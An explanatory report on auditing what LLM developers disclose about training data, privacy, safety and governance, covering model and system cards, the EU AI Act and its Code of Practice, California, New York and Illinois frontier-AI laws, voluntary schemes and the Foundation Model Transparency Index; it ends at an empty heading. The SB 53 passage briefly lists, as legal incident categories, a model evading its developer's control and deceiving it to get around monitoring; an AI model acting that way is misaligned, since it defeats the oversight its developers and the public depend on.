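# Auditing what LLM developers disclose about data, privacy, safety and governance

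## What an audit of a developer's transparency examines

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies sell these models as chatbots, coding assistants and components of other software. A model's developer is the company or institution that trains it and releases it or sells access to it. The developer knows many things that outsiders don't, such as which texts it used for training, what happens to users' conversations, which tests the model failed before release, and who had the authority to stop the release. It publishes some of this information in several kinds of documents. An audit of a developer's transparency is an outsider's check on those disclosures.

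*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes auditing as a systematic, independent process in which the auditor gathers evidence about what an entity does or is, evaluates it, and reports to the people with a stake in the result. In a transparency audit, the auditor checks what a developer has published against a list of indicators. Each indicator is one question with a stated rule for what counts as a sufficient answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores thirteen developers, gives each of its 100 indicators a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a disclosure that does. Coverage is the share of indicators that a developer's disclosures satisfy, so a developer that satisfies 6 of 20 indicators on training data has 30% coverage there.

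### Who reads the results

Regulators want to know whether a developer has met a legal duty, such as the EU AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training content, and they need answers in a form that lets them compare companies. Business customers choosing a product need to know what the model suits, where it fails and what happens to the documents their staff paste into it. Public bodies buy models too, so *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes grades for the documentation of 39 models.

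Authors, publishers and other rights holders ask whether their work is in the training data, whether anyone paid for it and how to keep future work out. Users ask who keeps their conversations and for how long. Researchers need enough detail to repeat a developer's tests. They also need to know whether the test questions were in the training data, since a model can score well on questions it has seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) adds investors and insurers, who have to price the risk.

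These readers want different information. Three hundred pages of test results may be what a researcher needs but useless to a novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books.

### The documents auditors read

Datasheets came first. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their version is a list of questions for dataset creators, including why the dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected it and who will maintain it.

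Model cards serve the same purpose for trained models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections, covering topics such as intended use, performance for different groups of people, and ethical considerations. One section is for training data, which they concede "may not be possible to provide in practice".

System cards began as broader overviews of a whole system, including how its components interact and how it uses different pieces of data (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*). Meta presented the format as a help to everyday users. LLM developers now use the name for the long technical document that accompanies a release and reports tests, risks and safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through a recent one, which includes a summary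 of training, tests for biological and cyber threats, safeguards, and attacks on the model when it works as an agent.

The length of such a card is a poor guide to what it covers. Anthropic's June 2026 card for two models runs to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the same release, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

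Privacy policies are older than LLMs and exist largely because data protection law requires companies to tell people what personal data they collect, why, and how long they keep it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued an early one in September 2023. Transparency reports began around 2010, when internet companies started publishing counts of government demands for user data. Social media platforms later added figures on how they enforce their rules. The term also covers the point-by-point answers that some LLM developers write for the index of Wan and colleagues.

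Any of a developer's disclosures can change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models follows good practice by including a changelog, dated two days after the card, that lists corrections to figures and to the description of one result. Not every revision comes with a changelog, and *Silent Revision* (2026) is entirely about undisclosed changes to safety frameworks. An auditor therefore has to record which version they read and on what day.

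### Four questions that audits run together

An audit of a developer's transparency can examine whether the developer published anything, whether the disclosure answers the question asked, whether it is true, and whether anyone can act on it. A single "transparency" score can refer to any of these.

A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of training data needs to know the name of the developer's crawler, the program that copies web pages, and how to tell it not to copy the site. A developer that says only that it respects publishers' choices hasn't provided this information. It needs to name the crawler and give the line a website should add to its settings. The newspaper can't tell from the developer's page whether the crawler obeys that line, although its own server records might show this. If the articles were copied two years ago, even a full and truthful answer leaves the newspaper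 with little it can do about them.

Auditors have had trouble with developers that publish something on a topic without answering the question. In earlier editions of the index, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". Wan and colleagues judged such descriptions useless, and now ask for a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. They also relaxed the rules for developers that lack a piece of information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre. A developer can now earn the point by admitting that it lacks the figure and naming the company that has it. This seems fair to the developer, but it means that a satisfied indicator doesn't always make the information public.

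Releasing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, lets anyone download and run the model. This is a large disclosure, but it doesn't describe the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Gebru and colleagues state that they do not intend datasheets to verify or prove what a dataset contains. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that even publishing everything, including data and training code, would not settle whether a developer's disclosures are true. Outsiders can rarely reproduce an LLM's training, so they can't confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights, and they may end up auditing some material the developer never used. The paper also argues that full disclosure carries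 risks, because attackers can exploit what they learn and anyone can search the data for copyrighted or personal material and sue. These risks are some reason to doubt that a developer should aim for full marks on every indicator, but a weaker reason to withhold details such as retention periods, which are of little use to an attacker.

Not every reader can act on a disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its model card to pursue remedies. Six years later, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reported a concern that such documentation serves practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. Practitioners do seem to respond to model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models.

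### Disclosure audits and practice audits

A disclosure audit checks only what a developer has published. Auditors can determine whether the developer has published anything on a question, whether it answers that question, and often whether a reader could act on the answer. They can identify a false statement only if it contradicts another public document or available outside evidence.

A practice audit checks what the developer actually does, using records, systems or staff that the public cannot access. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to undergo rigorous third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They argue that publication alone is not enough because public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. They add that some details should stay confidential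 and that many need an expert to interpret them.

Practice audits also have a weakness, because the developer has to grant access. Brundage and colleagues report that access usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Anyone can carry out a disclosure audit without the developer's permission, even on twenty developers at once, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it.

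Auditors have different degrees of access. Mökander and colleagues use a scale that starts with auditors who have only public information about how a developer built its model. Higher up, auditors can manipulate the model's parameters. At the top, they have everything the developer has, including the training data and the organisation's internal processes. Testers who prompt the public product and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims also belong near the bottom of the scale. They need no unpublished records and can sometimes show that a claim about the model is false, but they can't use this method to check a claim about who approved the release.

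### Four domains

An audit domain is a subject under which auditors group their indicators. Four domains cover most of what the readers described above want to know. The sample indicators here are paraphrased from Wan and colleagues, who group them differently.

| Domain | What it covers | Two sample indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What went into the model, where it came from, and how the developer obtained and processed it | What is the name of the developer's web crawler, and how can a site opt out? What mix of languages does the text contain? |
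| Personal information | What the developer collects about people, what it does with it, and what control they have | How does the developer tell users that it trains on their data? What is its policy on keeping and deleting data? |
| Safety | Which dangers the developer tests for, what it found, and what safeguards it applies | Did the developer test the model's risks before release and publish the results with it? Does it publish its risk thresholds? |
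| Governance | Who makes and reviews decisions, and what the developer records about incidents and effects on society | Does an internal or external body review core issues before deployment? Does the developer publish a policy protecting whistleblowers? |

Assessing each domain separately matters because developers disclose more about some subjects than others. *MÖVE*, which divides documentation into seven subjects, found a mean score of 97.0% for a model's architecture and properties and 48.4% for its training and data, a gap that an overall average would have hidden. Only 7 of the 39 models came with a full account of how the developer selected and cleaned the data. The domains also differ in how well anyone can measure them over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that standardized data for tracking progress on privacy does not exist.

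*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the scorecard, grouped its indicators by stage of the supply chain rather than by domain. "Upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, "model" indicators cover the model itself, and "downstream" indicators cover its distribution and use. The 2025 edition has 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream indicators. Training data accounts for 20 of the upstream indicators, and tests of risk fall under the model. Personal information is split between two groups, with the indicator on telling users upstream and the one on deleting their data downstream, so a privacy regulator would have to check both. The four domains have no natural place for the computing power, energy and water used in training, but the supply chain does.

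Mökander and colleagues divide audits into three layers according to what the auditor inspects. Governance audits examine the developer's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management. They need the highest level of access, and their full reports usually stay private. Model audits examine the LLM after its initial training and before release, testing characteristics such as robustness and how easily someone could extract training data from it. Application audits examine products built on the model, checking whether their purpose is legal and how they affect people over time. Public information is often enough for these. The results of each layer inform the others, so an application audit can, for example, check a limitation that a model audit found.

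This scheme is most useful for deciding whom to send and what access to ask for. It maps only loosely onto the four domains, and the two use the word "governance" differently. A governance audit in the three-layer scheme can cover how a developer obtains and curates its training data, which here belongs to the training-data domain. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap on this point, because training data also shapes a model's biases and is therefore relevant to model audits too.

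### An item in two domains

The four domains also overlap. If a developer trains its next model on people's conversations with its chatbot, those chats are training data, and a researcher will want to know how large a part they play. They are also personal information, since people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages. Disclosure documents have reflected this overlap from the start. "Datasheets for Datasets", by Gebru and colleagues, includes questions about notice, consent and the right to withdraw consent in a form about datasets.

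An auditor has to decide how to count a question that appears on two lists, because counting it twice roughly doubles its weight, even if nobody intended that. Suppose there are ten indicators on training data and ten on personal information, with the question about chats on both lists. There are then 19 different questions. Suppose the developer satisfies 10 of the other 18. If the auditor counts the chat question twice, a good answer gives 12 out of 20 (60%) and a bad one gives 10 out of 20 (50%). If the auditor counts it once, the scores are 11 out of 19 (58%) and 10 out of 19 (53%), so the answer changes the score by about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

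One remedy is to split the question. Wan and colleagues ask separately which products supply the user data and how people learn of it, and an auditor could put the first question under training data and the second under personal information. But a developer that won't name the products can hardly describe the notice it gives in each, so it would still lose two points for one omission. Alternatively, the auditor could leave the item in both domains, state that it appears in both, and report the two coverage figures without adding them together.

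## What laws, standards and voluntary frameworks ask developers to report

Auditors can take some of their questions from reporting frameworks, which are laws, standards or voluntary schemes that set out what developers should report, in what form and to whom. An indicator taken from a law carries more weight, because a developer that fails it may be breaking the law. The recipient matters to a disclosure audit because many of these reports go to a government office or a business customer and the public never sees them.

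### The EU AI Act

The AI Act calls a developer a "provider" and regulates LLMs as "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the text of the law as amended to July 2026, lists four duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must write separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to find and respect rights holders' opt-outs. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, following a template from the AI Office.

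Only the summary has to be public. Article 53 requires a provider to have a copyright policy but not to publish it. An auditor can still mark a developer down for keeping its policy private, but shouldn't call that a breach of the Act.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, don't have to prepare the two sets of documentation. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

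Article 55 covers those models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. Article 55 does not require them to publish any of this. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of the articles, states that authorities must treat everything they obtain, including trade secrets, as confidential.

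The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office would begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

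Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the AI Office can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. It keeps what it receives confidential.

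### The Code of Practice

The two articles are short and don't make clear how much a provider must do to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that addresses this problem. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A provider that signs the code can demonstrate compliance by following it. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them.

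The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a Model Documentation Form, on which a provider can record what Article 53 requires it to tell authorities and business customers. The copyright chapter turns the duty to have a copyright policy into practical steps, such as publishing information about the provider's crawlers and how they respond to opt-outs.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework for managing the risks and send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. After a serious incident, they must send the office a first report by a deadline that ranges from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. They publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess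 or reduce systemic risk. A company can therefore publish very little and argue that nothing more was necessary.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole code. The largest or best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). More than 180 organisations have signed a different code with a similar name, which covers labelling AI-generated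 content and not the duties described here.

A signature is weak evidence about transparency. It shows which route a provider has chosen for dealing with the AI Office, but an auditor still has to look for the published summaries.

### California's report and California's law

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts to help the state develop an approach to generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which their working group published in June 2025, names four areas where the public lacks information: how developers acquire their data, their safety and security practices, their tests before release, and the effects of their models once in use.

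Their main reason was that the industry hasn't settled on norms for transparency, which leaves "systemic opacity in key areas". They expected better information to help consumers, the public and future policymakers make decisions, and to improve accountability, competition and trust. They also drew on the history of consumer products and energy, where they saw a benefit in combining the industry's expertise with independent verification of its safety claims. They didn't think publication alone was enough, so they also recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, who can reveal things that developers don't volunteer, and creating a system for reporting harms, since even a perfectly designed safety policy can't prevent all of them.

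Alexander Wan, first author of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, was also in the report's writing group, so the four areas and the index's indicators, which overlap, were not chosen by independent groups.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act's findings cite the report, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws. But the legislature enacted only part of what the report had identified. The law covers safety practices and testing but not data acquisition, and it covers effects after release only as serious incidents.

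Most of the act's reporting duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A leak of a million users' conversations would ordinarily fall outside this definition, even though it would do those users serious harm.

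The act applies to a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the count includes computing used to refine the model later. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Outsiders can't always tell who has crossed the computing threshold, because developers don't have to publish how much computing they used. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of these definitions, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

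A large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that signal a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger from models used internally. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. *Silent Revision* found that some developers had quietly rewritten important parts of their safety frameworks. A large developer that did this now would be breaking the law.

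The developer must comply with its own framework, so the promises it publishes become enforceable. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, or to use phrases like "as appropriate" that make the framework hard to violate.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic version contains seven items:

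- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A company with a product page could easily meet these requirements. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results of those assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card or model card can contain all this. The act sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries, so anything from a paragraph to a 300-page card could satisfy it.

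The state receives more information than the public does. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic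 risk.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. They must also tell their officers and directors about these reports each quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. The chapter doesn't protect an engineer who works on data collection and finds that the company kept conversations it had promised to delete, though California's general whistleblower law might.

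Two smaller provisions help readers of the published documents. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It also allows redactions to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must keep the original for five years and, as far as it can, describe what kind of information it removed and why, so an auditor can at least see that something is missing.

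Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation. They apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but don't face this fine. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with an EU maximum of at least 3%.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The definitions, thresholds, ten framework subjects and contents of the release report in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. However,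 New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" them, and this difference could matter in court.

The deadlines and penalties differ more. In New York, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so. A large developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

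New York also requires large developers to register by filing a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contact people. They must renew it every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of registered developers, which should settle who counts as large, at least among companies that register. It can also write rules requiring further reports or publications, so New York's reporting duties may grow without a new law.

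New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November, the office had opened registration and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

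In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The whistleblower rules and a duty to file a disclosure with the state begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum fines are the same as in New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

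The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the big developers will operate in all three states. That seems right for the published documents, since a company has little reason to write separate frameworks for California and New York.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has opposed these laws from the start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one.

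Members of Congress have drafted two bills that would limit state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released theirs in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, so a federal disclosure duty would replace state ones. A draft from Senate negotiators goes further on both preemption and federal regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) reports that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal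 government block unsafe models.

New York was still preparing to enforce its law two months later. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. If Congress passed one of these bills, an auditor's indicators based on state law would lose their legal backing, but auditors could still read the frameworks and release reports that developers had already published.

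### Schemes that developers join by choice

In October 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework for the code. The framework is a seven-section questionnaire that covers, among other topics, how a developer identifies risks, governs itself, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content. Developers that take part answer in their own words and can update their answers each year. The OECD publishes the answers online but doesn't verify them. Developers face no penalty for not taking part or for giving poor answers.

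The questionnaire is unusually broad. Besides safety and governance, it covers whether a developer provides information about its sources of training data and discloses its privacy policies for personal data and users' prompts. A company can truthfully answer yes to these data and privacy questions without repeating any of the information, so an auditor should use the answers to find and read the documents that contain it.

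Two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC often come up, and neither requires a developer to tell the public anything. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and records with which an organisation controls its AI work. A company can hire a certification body to check that it meets these requirements. Certificates typically last three years, with shorter checks in between. The certification body examines internal practices that a disclosure audit cannot, but its evidence and findings usually stay private. The company may advertise its certificate, which tells the public only that it passed.

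ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people might need about an AI system, but it doesn't require developers to disclose any of it. It gives companies, customers and regulators common names for these items, so it's most useful to someone writing indicators.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit, approaches disclosure from the perspective of investors. In 2026 it published draft Disclosure Recommendations, meant to help companies decide what to include about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explained the thinking behind the drafts at the end of September, when they were still open for comment. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.

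Allison-Hope and Wallace take their test of materiality from financial reporting. Information is "material" if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. They give benchmark scores as an example of information that may help researchers and customers but will probably mean little to investors or policymakers. They would like companies to report more about where their real risks are concentrated and which manager or director is responsible for them. They also want regular reports that use the same topics and methods each time, so that readers can compare companies and years.

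Materiality is a problematic test because the company applies it. A developer that thinks its investors don't care where its training data came from can leave the subject out, and an author who isn't an investor has no claim under this standard. A fixed list of indicators is cruder, but the developer can't choose which topics it covers.

### The frameworks by domain

In the table below, "public" means the framework calls for at least one item in the domain to be published, even if only a short summary. "Regulator only" means all the information the framework calls for in that domain goes to an authority and none is published. Questions about personal data in the training material count only under training data. Illinois has no row because its law follows the same model as the other two states' laws.

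| Framework | Training data | Personal information | Safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 (law) | Public | Absent | Regulator only | Absent |
| AI Act, Article 55 (law) | Absent | Absent | Regulator only | Regulator only |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Public | Absent | Public, with conditions | Public, with conditions |
| California SB 53 (law) | Absent | Absent | Public | Public |
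| New York RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Absent | Absent | Public | Public |
| OECD reporting framework (voluntary) | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 12792 (voluntary) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Partnership on AI drafts (voluntary) | Public if material | Public if material | Public if material | Public if material |

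The table simplifies who receives some of this information. Under Article 53, developers also give test results to companies that build on the model, which are neither the public nor a regulator. The auditor who reviews a company's evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 is also neither. The governance cells for California and New York combine the developer's public description of its internal governance with incident reports that only the state receives.

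Personal information is the least covered domain. None of the four laws in the table covers it, and among the voluntary schemes only the OECD's has questions about it. Lawmakers had a reason to leave it out, since data-protection law already requires companies to tell people how they use their data. An auditor therefore has to find indicators for this domain outside these AI-specific frameworks.

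Training data is the next least covered area. Among the laws in the table, only the EU's requires developers to publish information about it, in the form of a summary. California has a separate statute on documenting training data, which CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions in its digest of SB 53. Safety has the most public duties, but the American ones concern catastrophic risk. A developer could comply with both state laws and publish nothing about whether its chatbot gives individual users dangerous medical advice.

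### Reports that the public never sees

A duty to report to a regulator adds nothing to a disclosure audit, because the auditor reads only what the developer has published. If a developer that satisfies four out of ten safety indicators sends the AI Office its complete test results, including failures, its coverage in the audit is still 40%.

An outsider can't check whether a developer filed the report the law requires, or whether the report was any good. If the auditor gives the point to every company that the duty covers, a careful developer and one that hides its incidents get the same mark, which shows only that the law applies to them.

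The public can't use public-records requests to get critical incident reports or assessments of risk from internal use in California or New York, because both states have exempted these documents. Each state will publish anonymised, combined figures on incidents every year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Readers may learn how many incidents a state reviewed, but not which developers had them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests passing confidential safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would let more officials see the reports but wouldn't make them public.

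Confidential reporting can still be useful. A developer may write more candidly about a security failure when attackers can't read the report, and a regulator can force the developer to fix the problem, which a scorecard can't. If the regulator then publishes a decision or the attorney general sues, an auditor has new evidence to use. But it is a mistake to count a law's existence as transparency, because the public could learn nothing new from laws that require developers to report only to the government.

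### AI that helps to build AI

Frameworks also go out of date as developers change how they work. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, presents this as a way to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in model development. The proposal comes while a task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

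Existing laws do not fully cover disclosure of how a developer uses one model to build the next. California and New York require assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which includes having a model write the training code for its successor. But these assessments are about danger, and their summaries go to the state. Neither law requires the developer to disclose how much of the work the model did. The EU's template for training-data summaries has a place for synthetic data, which is material that another model generated, but a model can also choose experiments, grade the new model's answers or run its safety tests.

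If auditors wanted to add this category, they could ask which of these jobs the developer gave to a model and how people checked the results. Questions about a model that writes training examples belong under training data, those about a model that runs safety tests belong under safety, and those about who checked its work belong under governance. If the proposal sends the answers only to the federal government, a public scorecard couldn't use them, so an auditor would have to ask developers to publish them as well.

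## Scoring thirteen developers on one list of 100 indicators

Unlike the laws and schemes described above, which apply to different developers and call for different information, the Foundation Model Transparency Index lets readers compare companies side by side. Foundation models are large models, including LLMs, that people can adapt to many tasks. Since 2023, a team led from Stanford has scored the companies that build them on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company's total is the percentage of indicators it satisfies.

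For the first edition, in October 2023, the team searched for public information on ten developers. The average score was 37, and the highest was 54. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that no developer disclosed significant information about what happened once people were using its model, such as the number of users or how someone harmed could seek redress. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept the same indicators but asked companies to write reports on themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers 14 developers. The average rose to 58, and the highest score was 85. Much of the rise came from those reports, in which companies published information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

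Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the index's third edition on 9 December 2025. The project's page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, still showed those results in July 2026, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. The latest scores therefore cover the models that companies treated as their flagships in May 2025, not later releases such as Anthropic's June 2026 models.

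### From a list of questions to a score

The team wrote the new indicators between January and March 2025, and its advisory board and other researchers reviewed them. The *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, prints every rule next to IBM's answer. Some rules require precise detail. To earn the point for the mix of languages in its training text, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, give the proportions to two significant figures, and explain how it identified the languages. Other rules require only partial disclosure. Companies had disclosed nothing on some topics in earlier editions, so the team now asks for only the five largest sources of each kind of data.

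In late April the team contacted 23 companies, leaving out universities, non-profits and companies that hadn't released a model in 2025. Seven agreed to write reports. The team wrote reports itself for six others that it considered too important to omit, for a total of 13, and didn't score the remaining ten. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to enterprises. The third excuse looks weak, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to enterprises. The average score covers only the 13 chosen companies, not the whole industry.

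The seven companies had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request. For the other six, the team searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking member reviewed the Chinese documents of Alibaba and DeepSeek. In parallel, an AI agent searched for information on the same six companies.

Scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators requires 1,300 decisions. Two team members made each one independently, and they agreed 89.4% of the time, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. They settled the 138 disagreements by discussion. The agreement rate is good evidence that the rules are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. But both scorers read the same report, so their agreement isn't evidence that the answers are true.

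The team then sent every company, including those that hadn't taken part, its draft scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

### What the AI agent found and missed

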